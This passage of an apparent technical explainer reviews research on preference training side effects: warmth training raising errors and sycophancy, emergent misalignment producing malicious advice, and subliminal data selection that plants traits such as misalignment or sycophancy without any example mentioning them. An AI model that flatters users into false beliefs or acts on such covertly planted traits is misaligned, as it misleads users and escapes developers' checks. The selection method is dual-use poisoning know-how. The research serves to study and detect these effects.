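The models also became more alike. Before training, Qwen was more methodical and formal, Llama more colloquial, and Gemma more excitable and even anxious. The average rank correlation between their trait scores (1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones) rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the loving persona.

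The constitution may not be the only cause of this convergence. GLM wrote the chosen responses for all three models, so the models may have picked up some of GLM's other preferences. The rejected responses were each model's own ordinary answers, so DPO trained each model away from the habits that had distinguished it. Training a persona this way may therefore remove parts of the original model's manner that the developer didn't mean to change.

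The trained persona was also hard to switch off. Maiya and colleagues added instructions such as "Ignore any notions of role-play" to 500 prompts and had a classifier identify the persona from the answers. On average, the trained models stayed in character more reliably than models given the persona only in a system prompt. This is useful if users try to break the persona, but it could make the model ignore a reasonable request for a plain answer.

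### Checking the claim of no degradation

Maiya and colleagues conclude that training did not reduce general ability, except in the malicious persona, whose constitution encourages misleading answers. They ran five benchmarks on three of the eleven personas. The table shows three of those benchmarks: TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions (standard error about 1.2 points); HellaSwag, which tests commonsense completion (about 0.5 points); and MMLU, which tests broad knowledge (about 3.1 to 3.6 points).

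| Model | Persona | TruthfulQA | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 45.9 | 60.8 | 67.4 |
| | Flourishing | 42.9 | 59.2 | 64.1 |
| | Loving | 45.4 | 58.6 | 65.3 |
| | Malicious | 34.1 | 56.7 | 53.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 54.7 | 59.2 | 74.1 |
| | Flourishing | 47.9 | 60.4 | 74.2 |
| | Loving | 47.4 | 59.3 | 74.4 |
| | Malicious | 35.6 | 58.2 | 73.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | None | 43.9 | 50.1 | 60.6 |
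| | Flourishing | 44.5 | 56.1 | 59.5 |
| | Loving | 46.6 | 55.4 | 59.2 |
| | Malicious | 35.8 | 53.8 | 56.8 |

Llama's MMLU score fell from 67.4 to 64.1 with the flourishing persona. The drop could easily be chance if the published standard errors of 3.3 and 3.4 are right, but they look too large. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so simple sampling error at this score would be about 0.4 points. The published figures may be averages of the errors for individual subjects, in which case the drop could be real.

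Qwen's TruthfulQA results contradict the conclusion more clearly. Its score fell by 6.8 points with the flourishing persona and 7.3 with the loving one, each about four times the standard error of the difference. Both personas are benign, and the flourishing constitution describes a candid assistant that tells hard truths. Gemma's scores rose slightly with both personas.

Averaging the benchmarks would hide this fall behind Qwen's gain on WinoGrande. DPO and SFT both contributed to the final models, so the figures don't show which stage caused either change.

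### Training for warmth

The clearest evidence that a pleasant manner can affect accuracy comes from an SFT experiment in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026, *Nature*; preprint 2025). The researchers took 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style. They told it to preserve the meaning and the facts, and checked a random sample of 50. They then trained five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten responses.

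The warm models had higher error rates than the originals on all four tests, by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. The average increase depended on what else the user wrote.

| User's message | Additional errors by warm models |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 points |
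| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 points |
| The question and a false belief | 11 points |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

These estimates come from separate statistical models, so small differences between rows mean little. Overall, the warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm a false belief. The abstract also reports error increases of 10 to 30 points, which must refer to particular models and conditions, since the averages are mostly lower.

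Three further checks help to isolate warmth as the cause. Warm responses were shorter, but an increase of 7.0 points remained after adjusting for length. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. Refusals of harmful requests and scores on general knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, except that Llama 3.1 8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm and cold responses may still have differed in ways other than warmth.

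The training responses were meant to be as accurate as the originals, so the models probably did not copy the errors from the training responses. Checking the facts in every response would catch a mistake in a chosen response, but it would not prevent this problem.

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with preference pairs. If the warm rewrite were the chosen response and the original the rejected one, both would contain the same facts, so the ratio formula from the second section predicts no direct pressure on accuracy. It is unknown whether accuracy would still fall.

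With the loving persona, the nearest equivalent, TruthfulQA scores fell by 7.3 points for Qwen and 0.5 for Llama but rose by 2.7 for Gemma. Qwen's score fell just as much with the candid persona, which also makes warmth an unlikely explanation. The benchmark scored the probabilities of fixed answers and did not include users with false beliefs, so it would miss much of what Ibrahim and colleagues observed.

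Evidence from prompting is also mixed. When Ibrahim and colleagues put the warmth instructions in a system prompt, accuracy fell less, and less consistently, than after training. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) found that models were more sycophantic when role-playing more agreeable characters. But most of the models were less sycophantic with any character than with none. A developer therefore needs to compare a new persona with both the original model and a differently styled version of it.

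### Emergent misalignment

The most extreme case of narrow data changing general conduct is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on harmful examples from one domain becomes broadly harmful. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that their models did not do this when trained on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational. The result with educational code suggests that the apparent intention behind the responses mattered as well as their content.

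In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it to incorrect advice on eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for ways to make money quickly, GPT-4o trained on bad car advice gave suggestions that included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Training on correct advice about the same subjects did not have this effect. Subtly wrong advice produced slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, and subtle errors are also harder to find when checking a dataset.

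Researchers disagree about how common emergent misalignment is. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports it in every model family tested, including models with only 0.5 billion parameters. Models trained on its bad-advice datasets gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, compared with 6% for insecure code. But *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Models in that study usually learned the intended task before they became misaligned, so differences in training length could explain part of the disagreement, and differences in data could also contribute.

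### One set of harmful pairs, three kinds of training

Nearly all this work uses SFT, but Puri and Prakash compared SFT, DPO and reward-model training on the same data. Each run used 1,000 of the advice pairs described earlier, either all medical or all financial, with the harmful answer marked as chosen.

They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3-8B with SFT on the harmful answers alone, and with DPO on the full pairs. They also trained two reward models that another team had built from these language models. They tested on 799 new pairs across eight subjects, written by a different model than the training data. The table shows how often the harmful answer had the higher average log-probability per token for the language models, and how often it had the higher score for the reward models.

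| Training | Llama, medical data | Llama, financial data | Qwen, medical data | Qwen, financial data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, none | 24.8% | 24.8% | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| Language model, SFT | 54.2% | 56.1% | 46.3% | 47.4% |
| Language model, DPO | 66.8% | 71.2% | 30.0% | 30.9% |
| Reward model, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward model, trained | 87.6% | 97.6% | 91.5% | 95.7% |

One of their tables gives 95.5% for the Llama reward model trained on financial data, but the results for the eight subjects average 97.6%.

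DPO changed Llama more than SFT did, but changed Qwen much less. In Llama, the effect spread well beyond the training subject. After DPO on medical pairs, the preference for harmful answers rose from 16.2% to 68.7% on medical questions and from 15% to 70% on legal ones.

The pattern was different in the models' own writing. Puri and Prakash sampled answers to eight open-ended questions from Betley and colleagues' work, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. A judge counted an answer as misaligned if it was coherent but scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment. After SFT, 1.2% to 8% of answers were misaligned, while none of the 800 sampled after DPO were, so the true rate for DPO is probably below about 0.4%.

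The DPO models may still have been unsafe advisers. The likelihood test used requests for advice, while the writing test used more general questions, so the two results differ in both the measure and the prompts. The reward models' results show that the prompts matter. On pairs written for the eight open-ended questions, the Llama reward models preferred the harmful answer 16.9% and 36.9% of the time, far less than on the advice pairs.

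How often the reward models preferred the harmful answer also varied widely between questions. The two models preferred it in 69% and 90% of pairs for a question about a husband, but in only 0% and 3% for one about historical figures. This fits Askin and colleagues' finding that harmful conduct spreads most readily to the same kind of task. Finding out whether the DPO models had learned to give bad advice would require sampling their answers to new requests for advice.

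Likelihood displacement, described in the previous section, could also explain why DPO changed Llama's ranking more than SFT did without producing misaligned answers. DPO may have made both responses in each pair less likely and shifted the lost probability to other sound answers, whereas SFT directly raises the probability of harmful text. The published preference rates only compare the two responses with each other, so they can't confirm this.

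The study also ran most settings only once, with one pass over 1,000 pairs, so longer training with DPO might still produce harmful answers. Reward models may also look more vulnerable because their score is a direct judgement of an answer, while a language model's ranking of two given texts need not appear in its output.

### The politeness control

To separate the effects of harmful data from those of narrow training in general, Puri and Prakash trained the reward models on the politeness pairs described earlier, in which both answers gave sound medical advice. They report this control only for the reward models, not for DPO.

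Training for politeness made the Llama reward model prefer harmful advice in 9.5% of the test pairs, up from none, and the Qwen reward model in 7.3%. On medical questions, the subject of the training pairs, Llama's rate was 22.2%. Llama's overall rate rose from 9.5% to 19.4% when training changed all the weights instead of a small added set. But preference for harm stayed near zero on the eight open-ended questions.

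The Llama scores show how this happened. Before politeness training, the sound answer led by 37.1 points on average, or 2.8 times the standard deviation of the gaps. Afterwards, it led by 3.0 points, or 1.3 standard deviations. The model still usually favoured sound advice, but the lead was small enough that other features of the answers could reverse the ranking more often.

Those features may include reassurance and hedging. The harmful answers were often more reassuring, and in the test set they also contained more hedging words, which the politeness pairs had taught the model to favour. The result therefore shows that a benign training target can come with a confound, but it is only weak evidence that politeness itself makes a model tolerate harm.

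The narrowing of scores may not occur with DPO. Narrow training made the reward models' internal representations of sound and harmful answers almost identical, reducing the angle between them in the Llama reward model from 27.6° to about 4°. DPO on the harmful pairs instead increased the corresponding angle in the Llama language model from 19° to between 51° and 56°.

### Other results with DPO

Other experiments confirm that DPO's training figures can change greatly without changing what a model writes. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three failed attempts to teach a small Brazilian-Portuguese model to refuse harmful requests. In one attempt, training accuracy was nearly perfect, yet the model refused none of 16 test requests. By contrast, the three misaligned models in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) gave misaligned answers to 27% to 35% of prompts outside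 their training domain, and their likelihoods also shifted towards the misaligned response in nine of ten validation pairs.

But DPO can also change general conduct. *Emergent Alignment* (2026) reports that a training loss containing a DPO term, with misaligned answers as the rejected responses, steered a model towards aligned conduct when SFT alone did not. Yoon, Jeung and colleagues found in *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* that even harmless preference pairs can weaken a model's refusals. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, described in the previous section, refusals fell sharply after DPO on pairs meant to increase them. Puri and Prakash's 0 in 800 therefore applies to their data, prompts and amount of training, and doesn't show that DPO generally prevents broad changes.

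### Why the effects spread

One explanation is that training strengthens internal features that represent a kind of character. Wang and colleagues looked for such features in GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. From 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 whose activity had increased most after training on bad advice. They adjusted these one at a time while the model wrote, and found ten that strongly controlled misalignment.

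The most effective feature represented what the researchers call a toxic persona. Increasing it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and reducing it suppressed such answers in the misaligned versions. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the feature directly. OpenAI reasoning models that were rewarded for bad advice during training sometimes referred to a persona such as "AntiGPT" in their written reasoning.

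Soligo and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for why narrow training changes general conduct. As Puri and Prakash summarise it, a model can learn to give harmful advice in one domain only, but the general solution reaches a lower loss for the same size of weight change and is more robust to small disturbances.

A simplified picture shows why this could happen. Suppose one change to the weights, in direction *g*, makes advice worse on every subject. A second change, in a perpendicular direction *s*, cancels that effect outside medicine and does nothing within it. With amounts *a* and *b* of the two, the total size of the change is

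$$R=\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$$

Training on medical data rewards only *a*. If the cancellation requires *b* to equal *a*, a narrow solution of size *R* has *a* = *R*/√2, so its effect on medical answers is 29% smaller than that of a general solution of the same size. If the data contain no examples from other subjects, nothing in the loss offsets this reduction.

The two explanations are compatible. A persona feature already in the model could provide the direction *g*, which would make the general change easy to learn. Results from reinforcement learning support this idea. Wang and colleagues point out that a reward is a single number and carries much less information than a full example response, yet rewarding bad advice was enough to cause broad misalignment.

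*Re-Emergent Misalignment* proposes instead that narrow training erodes the model's earlier safety training. This may contribute, but it cannot be the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues repeated their SFT experiments on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and it became misaligned to a similar degree.

### What this predicts for a benign behaviour

None of these explanations is specific to harmful data, so each makes a prediction about ordinary custom behaviours.

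| Explanation | Exuberant brand voice | Asking before acting |
|---|---|---|
| Training strengthens a persona | The agent also shows other traits of exuberant people, such as flattery or overpromising | The assistant becomes more cautious in general |
| A general solution is easier to learn | Exuberance appears in every kind of reply | The assistant also asks about clear requests |
| Training erodes safety | Refusals weaken | Refusals weaken |

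The warmth study fits the persona explanation best. Giving wrong answers does not help a model imitate replies that are warm and accurate, so the efficiency of a general solution cannot by itself explain the errors. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people who write warmly often also accommodate others, for example by avoiding contradiction, and that the models learned this association. General erosion also explains the errors poorly, since cold training on the same conversations did not reduce accuracy much and warm training left refusals intact.

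However, the persona explanation does not always predict the right change. A candid character should have raised Qwen's TruthfulQA score, but the score fell. The prediction also depends on which character the pairs suggest to the model, which may not be the one the developer described. In OpenAI's demonstration, for example, the trained model promised to check an order's status. This looks like overpromising, but it could equally have come from a difference in the content of the pairs.

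For the subscription assistant, the mirrored pairs described earlier should reduce both leakage and changes in character. Always asking would be wrong on every control pair, so that general solution would no longer have the lower loss. The same questions and direct answers appear as both chosen and rejected responses, so the pairs do not consistently favour a more cautious or more decisive character. A brand voice has no such balance if every chosen response is exuberant and every rejected one is blunt. If these explanations are right, training a tone is more likely to change other traits than training a behaviour that depends on the request, but nobody has compared the two directly.

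## Effects that cannot be seen by reading the pairs

Comparing enough pairs can reveal confounds such as length, emojis and telltale phrases, but a dataset can also train a trait that none of its examples mentions. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this effect for SFT in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They gave one model a system prompt telling it to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a second model on the numbers. The second model then named the owl as its favourite animal more often.

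Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* that ordinary preference data can have similar effects. They only chose which pairs to keep from an existing dataset, without writing or editing any.

### The selection score

Their method, logit-linear selection, starts with a system prompt *s* that describes a trait. A model computes the log-probability of both responses in each pair, with and without this prompt. The pair's score is

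$$w=\bigl[\log\pi(y_c\mid x,s)-\log\pi(y_r\mid x,s)\bigr]-\bigl[\log\pi(y_c\mid x)-\log\pi(y_r\mid x)\bigr]$$

The score is positive when the system prompt strengthens the model's preference for the chosen response. For example, the system prompt could describe a love of owls, while the pair could be about household budgets, with no mention of owls in either response.

| Log-probability | Without the owl prompt | With the owl prompt |
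|---|---|---|
| Chosen response | −60 | −63 |
| Rejected response | −58 | −66 |
| Chosen minus rejected | −2 | +3 |

If the owl prompt raises the log-probability of the chosen response by 3 and lowers that of the rejected one by 2, the score is 3 − (−2) = 5. Researchers usually divide the score by the length of the two responses, then keep the pairs with the highest values.

The score has the same form as the margin in the DPO loss, except that the change in each log-probability comes from the system prompt instead of training. With β at 0.1, a model that behaved as if it had been given the owl prompt would have a margin of 0.5 on this pair and a loss of 0.474, compared with 0.693 before training. Behaving like an owl lover is therefore one way to reduce the loss on a dataset of high-scoring pairs.

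### Why slight tilts add up

Aden-Ali and colleagues explain the effect with an approximation called log-linearity:

$$\log\pi(y\mid x,s)\approx\phi(s)\cdot\psi(x,y)$$

The vector φ(*s*) depends only on the system prompt, and ψ(*x*, *y*) only on the user's prompt and the response. Earlier measurements on a range of models suggest that vectors with about 10,000 dimensions capture most of the structure. Writing ∅ for an empty system prompt, the score becomes

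$$w\approx v\cdot u,\qquad v=\phi(s)-\phi(\varnothing),\qquad u=\psi(x,y_c)-\psi(x,y_r)$$

Here *v* is the direction the system prompt moves the model, and *u* is the direction the pair pushes it. All pairs have equal weight at the start of DPO, so the first update moves the model along the sum of their *u* vectors. If that sum points towards *v*, the model's answers to other prompts, including questions about its favourite animal, change roughly as they would under the system prompt.

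An idealised calculation shows how large the sum can become. Suppose each *u* has length 1 and a random direction in 10,000 dimensions, and a developer keeps the top-scoring 25,000 of 250,000 pairs. Their average component along the trait direction is only about 0.0175, so a typical pair is within about one degree of perpendicular to it. But these components all have the same sign and add up to about 440. In the other directions, positive and negative components mostly cancel, leaving a total length of about 160, so the sum points within about 20 degrees of the trait direction. If the 25,000 pairs were picked at random, the sum's component along that direction would typically be only about 1.6, positive or negative.

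Real pairs are not random in this way, because they also share directions such as helpfulness. Those directions add up too, so the trait appears alongside whatever else the model learns from the data. This may be why preference data suit the method better than SFT data. According to Aden-Ali and colleagues, the examples in an SFT dataset are often less diverse and all point towards the behaviour the dataset was built for.

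The argument depends on two further assumptions, which Syla and Li (2026) state explicitly in lecture notes also called *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*. The first is that fine-tuning mainly changes φ(∅) and leaves ψ almost unchanged. The second, needed for the effect to transfer between models, is that ψ is similar across them. Under assumptions of this kind, Aden-Ali and colleagues prove that the trained model's margins on the selected pairs correlate with those of the prompted model. The theorem does not predict how often the trait appears in the trained model's responses.

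### Experiments with selected pairs

*Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them* (Shetty, 2026) used OLMo 2 7B Instruct to score pairs from Tulu 2.5, a large public preference dataset for general assistants. The researchers kept the top 10%, leaving out pairs directly related to the trait. They then trained several models on the selection and tested them without the system prompt.

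| Trait in the system prompt | Restriction on the data | Test after training |
|---|---|---|
| Loves a particular animal and always brings it up | No pair mentions the animal | How often responses mention the animal |
| Always replies in a particular language | Every pair is in English | How often responses are in that language |
| Is an evil ruler who wants to subordinate humanity | No pair is directly related | How many responses a language model judges misaligned |

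The first two tests used 100 responses to each of ten general-knowledge questions. All three kinds of trait appeared after training. When asked about personal budgeting, one model described large unexpected bills as "the elephant in the bushes". The traits also appeared in models from different families than the model that scored the pairs. Number sequences, by contrast, usually transfer traits only when both models derive from the same model.

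*Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, a LessWrong post, reports an independent replication in which training on the top 5% of a large preference dataset gave OLMo 2 1B a preference for owls. The preference appeared more often as the LoRA rank increased, which lets training adjust more parameters. In the post's SFT experiments on number sequences, a higher rank weakened the effect. The researchers have no explanation for the reversal.

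*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) extended the method to sycophancy. Hu and colleagues used OLMo 2 1B Instruct to score 740,000 pairs from Tulu 2.5, then kept 25,000 for sycophancy and another 25,000 for misalignment. They trained five models on each set, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Models trained on the selected pairs showed more of the intended trait than both the untrained models and models trained on a random subset of preference data. The comparison with the random subset rules out the possibility that any 25,000 pairs would have done the same.

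### Recovering the trait from the data

Hu and colleagues also tried to find the trait without knowing what it was. If a dataset trains a model to behave as if it had a certain system prompt, then a search for the system prompt that best fits the data should find something similar. Their method, SALVE, does this in three steps:

1. It freezes the model, puts 256 adjustable vectors where the system prompt would go, and trains only these vectors on the DPO loss.
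2. It asks the model to repeat its system prompt, which makes the model put the vectors into words.
3. It builds the text one sentence at a time, keeping the candidates that give the lowest loss on 256 training pairs.

One text recovered from the misalignment data began "Imagine you're a malevolent AI." Another, from the sycophancy data, contained a promise to give only compliments, but also a claim to be "very judgmental about carbs". The remark about carbs shows that these descriptions can contain invented details.

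Hu and colleagues scored the recovered texts with two language models. The first read each text and predicted five changes in behaviour, and the second checked whether any prediction matched the trait. They ran SALVE three times for each trained model. For almost all trained models, at least one run produced a text from which the first language model often identified the trait. On random subsets, the recovered texts were almost always generic and scored close to zero.

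The method also recovered traits from number sequences that had barely changed the model trained on them. A recovered description is therefore a reason to test for the trait, but it doesn't show that training will produce it. SALVE may be less useful on custom data than these results suggest, because a single text tends to capture only a dataset's most prominent effect. In a brand-voice dataset, that would be the brand voice.

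### Signals in the labels alone

In all these experiments, the selection determined which texts the model trained on. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a judge can pass a trait to the model being trained when that model writes every response itself.

One experiment used two copies of Qwen 2.5 7B. For each prompt, the first copy wrote five continuations of a number sequence. The second copy acted as judge, with a system prompt telling it to love cats, lions or pandas. It scored each continuation by how much the system prompt raised the continuation's log-probability. The highest-scoring continuation became the chosen response, and the lowest-scoring one became the rejected response.

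Magistrali and colleagues trained one model on these labels, one on the same labels swapped and a control on a neutral judge's labels, using up to 30,000 pairs for each. They then asked each model to pick its favourite of five animals, wording the question in 50 ways. The table shows the change in preference for the judge's animal (the paper gives no unit) and how often each model gave that animal a higher probability than the control did.

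| Judge's animal | Change, biased labels | Change, swapped labels | Above control, biased labels | Above control, swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +5.47 | −7.87 | 80% | 2% |
| Lion | +9.51 | −3.73 | 96% | 4% |
| Panda | +0.29 | −1.07 | 44% | 28% |

For cats and lions, DPO shifted the preference in the expected direction, and swapping the labels reversed the shift. SFT on the chosen responses alone had a much smaller effect. For cats, the gap between the biased and swapped models was 1.2 with SFT and 13.3 with DPO. For pandas, DPO had almost no effect.

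Picking the best and worst of five responses has 20 possible outcomes, so the judge's choice can carry about 4.3 bits per pair, rather than the single bit the paper describes. The judge also scored responses by log-probability, which is unlike normal judging. When the prompted judge instead read two continuations and chose one in writing, the model trained on its labels showed a stronger preference for the target animal than the swapped model on 0% of questions for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas. With no signal, the average should be around 50%.

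These results are in the wrong direction, and they also show a weakness of the measure. The 50 questions are variations of one question, so a chance difference between two trained models can affect nearly all of the answers. The 96% for lions therefore doesn't show that a second training run would give the same result.

The abstract states that the traits strengthen when researchers repeat the procedure on the trained models. This happened with SFT, but with DPO the gap between the biased and swapped models shrank for all three animals, including from 13.3 to 8.2 for cats.

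### A trait that nobody selected

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, provide the best evidence that hidden effects also arise by accident. They studied OLMo 3 7B, whose developers have published its training data and intermediate versions. When a user disputed a correct answer, the model abandoned it 12.5% of the time after SFT and 31.6% of the time after DPO.

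The pairs contain almost nothing that would explain this. Only 4% are multi-turn conversations, and the user corrects a fact in only 11 pairs, none of which rewards false agreement. A language model labelled 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones as agreeing with the user's view. When exactly one response in a pair endorsed a false belief, it was the rejected one 89% of the time.

In about half of the pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen response and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one, following the weak-pair method of Geng and colleagues. Blank and colleagues regenerated these responses with other models and trained a new version on each set.

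| Chosen model | Rejected model | Chosen model's own rate | Rejected model's own rate | Rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-0.6B | 13.6% | 0.6% | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-32B | 0.6% | 13.6% | 0.6% |
| OLMo-2-7B | OLMo-2-32B | 46.4% | 27.1% | 17.9% |
| OLMo-2-32B | OLMo-2-7B | 27.1% | 46.4% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-4B | 5.3% | 6.7% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B | 6.7% | 5.3% | 6.6% |

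Blank and colleagues conclude that the ratio between the two source models' own rates determines the result. Across 15 pairs of models, the logarithm of this ratio explained 76% of the variation in the trained models.

The last two rows don't fit, however. Qwen3-14B gives in slightly less often than Qwen3-4B, yet preferring its responses almost doubled the starting rate. The difference in capability may also matter. Several of the user's challenges are commands, such as "Correct yourself immediately", and responses from a stronger model may teach a model to follow commands more readily. But capability can't be the whole explanation, because preferring the smaller OLMo model's responses to the larger one's also raised the rate.

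The effect also appeared in a second model, Tülu 3 8B. Training on its original preference data, which contains responses from many models, lowered the rate from 11.4% to 7.0%. When Blank and colleagues kept the prompts but took the responses from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, the rate rose to 27.0%.

### How easily the effects appear and disappear

The number of pairs makes a large difference. When OLMo 3 was trained on random subsets of the Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B pairs, its rate was 14.3% with 10,000 pairs, 27.3% with 50,000 and 33.0% with 100,000. In the LessWrong replication, DPO on number sequences used a prompted model's numbers as chosen and the unprompted model's as rejected. About 26,000 pairs had almost no effect, but about 250,000 transmitted the trait at every LoRA rank tested.

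How well logit-linear selection works also depends on the dataset. Blank and colleagues reproduced its effect on Tulu 2.5 but found little effect on OLMo 3's weak pairs. There, the 25,000 top-scoring pairs raised sycophancy by less than 3 points more than 25,000 random pairs did, even with the original method's settings (a low β, a high learning rate and only the first 20 tokens of each response). With OLMo 3's normal settings, there was no difference. Blank and colleagues suggest that these pairs all contain a little of the signal already, so selection adds little.

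The wording of the system prompt also matters. Hu and colleagues selected their sycophancy data with a prompt that called the model "extremely sycophantic". When Blank and colleagues tried that prompt on OLMo 3, it raised the share of abandoned answers by only 0.8 points, while a prompt beginning "You yield to social pressure" raised it by 16. The two studies therefore measure different behaviours, though both call them sycophancy.

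*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) found that an SFT version of the selection score worked better for simple preferences than for open-ended behaviours such as resisting shutdown. Most demonstrations involve a favourite animal, so they probably overstate how easily a complex trait would spread.

A test can also miss a trait that is present. For the first thousand steps of one SFT run in the LessWrong post, the model almost never named the cat as its favourite animal, although the probability of that answer was rising from the start. The sampling settings excluded unlikely tokens, so the trait seemed to appear suddenly.

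### Borrowed datasets, judges and filters

A developer who borrows a preference dataset should find out who wrote the responses and how the dataset's makers chose the pairs. If the dataset is a selection from a larger public one, the developer can measure the effect of the selection by training one model on it and another on a random subset of the same size, then comparing the two. If one model wrote all the chosen responses and another wrote all the rejected ones, the developer should also test how those two models behave, because the trained model may learn a difference between them that readers can't see in the responses.

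Reading the data is a weak check on its own. Ye and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers to predict the side effects of 64 SFT datasets. The researchers were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A frontier language model was right 86% of the time on the same datasets, so asking one for predictions is worthwhile.

Removing suspicious pairs may not help either. Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 pairs whose effect on the model's internal activity most resembled the unwanted change, but sycophancy did not fall. When a signal is spread this widely, changing the source models is more promising than searching for bad examples.

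The evidence about model judges is less worrying for ordinary use, because the judge that gave written verdicts did not reliably pass on its preference. A judge that ranks responses by log-probability under a persona is riskier. Its system prompt should describe only the criterion the developer wants to apply.

Suppose a company filters pairs by giving a model its full brand persona and keeping those whose chosen response the persona makes more likely. This is logit-linear selection, and it can train every part of the persona, including parts that no pair mentions.

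Generating chosen responses under a temporary instruction, as described earlier, has a related effect. If the chosen responses come from a model with instruction *s* and the rejected ones from the same model without it, the average score for *s* is

$$\mathbb{E}[w]=\mathrm{KL}(\pi_s\,\|\,\pi_\varnothing)+\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\varnothing\,\|\,\pi_s)$$

where π<sub>*s*</sub> is the model with the instruction and π<sub>∅</sub> the model without it. This is positive whenever the instruction changes the responses at all, even on prompts where the target behaviour is not visible. The number-sequence pairs in the LessWrong replication had this form and needed far more than 26,000 examples to have a clear effect, so a project with a few thousand pairs probably runs little risk from neutral text alone. It is still sensible to leave out of the instruction anything the model should not learn, such as enthusiasm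 for the company's products when the target behaviour is only to ask clarifying questions.

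## Keeping the behaviour within bounds and testing for side effects

A dataset made only of trigger pairs contains no example in which the target behaviour is wrong, so the loss does not restrict the behaviour to the prompts that should trigger it. Developers can add such examples, train more gently, or do both. Published evidence favours adding examples, because gentler training usually weakens the behaviour along with its side effects.

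### Control pairs

In the mirrored control pairs described earlier, the target behaviour is the rejected response. For the subscription assistant, a question loses to a direct answer whenever the request is clear. How many of these pairs a dataset needs depends on how well the model can tell clear requests from ambiguous ones. In the worst case it can't tell them apart at all, so the margin in favour of asking is *m* on every trigger pair and −*m* on every control pair. If a share *q* of the pairs are trigger pairs, the average loss is

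$$-q\log\sigma(m)-(1-q)\log\sigma(-m)$$

which is lowest at *m* = log(*q*/(1 − *q*)).

| Share of control pairs | Margin at the lowest loss | Lowest loss without using the request |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | No limit | 0 |
| 10% | 2.20 | 0.325 |
| 25% | 1.10 | 0.562 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.693 |

The loss starts at 0.693. If one pair in ten is a control, a model can cut the loss by more than half just by becoming more likely to ask about everything. If half the pairs are controls, that change doesn't reduce the loss at all, so the loss can fall only if the model uses the request to decide whether to ask. Real models can partly distinguish the requests from the start, so a smaller share of controls may be enough, but equal numbers are still a sensible default when the control prompts are near misses.

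The most direct test of control data is an older study, *RLVF* (2024), in which Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues trained Mistral 7B Instruct on 100 different instructions, one at a time. Each instruction applied only in some contexts, such as "respond with only a code snippet" for specific Python questions. The model's ordinary answer was the rejected response, and its own revision of that answer was the chosen one. For each instruction, they also collected 960 near-miss prompts, such as a question about whether Python or Julia is more popular, and 960 unrelated prompts. They added an SFT term to the DPO loss to train the model to reproduce its original answers to both sets of prompts.

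GPT-4 scored each new answer against the original model's on a scale from −1 to 1, or a program did so when the instruction was easy to check. Adherence is the average score where the instruction applies. Spread is the average absolute score where the instruction doesn't apply.

| Method | Adherence | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 |
| Instruction in the prompt, with reasoning about whether it applies | 0.402 | 0.246 |
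| SFT on the revised answers | 0.470 | 0.269 |
| SFT with control prompts | 0.367 | 0.133 |
| DPO | 0.326 | 0.517 |
| DPO with control prompts | 0.563 | 0.150 |

With DPO, control prompts cut spread by about 70% and raised adherence, whereas with SFT they reduced both. The rise in adherence is suspicious, because control prompts should not make a model follow an instruction better where it applies. Plain DPO may have damaged the model, and the added SFT term may have kept its answers coherent. The spread score also counts random differences between two answers, so some of the 0.517 may be unrelated to the instruction.

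These controls preserve whatever the starting model does, including its faults. An assistant that already asks needless questions would learn to keep asking them, whereas a reversed pair trains against them. The model's own answers are more useful for prompts with no natural opposite response, such as a request for a recipe. A developer could use reversed pairs for near misses and the model's own answers for everything else, though Stephan and colleagues did not test reversed pairs.

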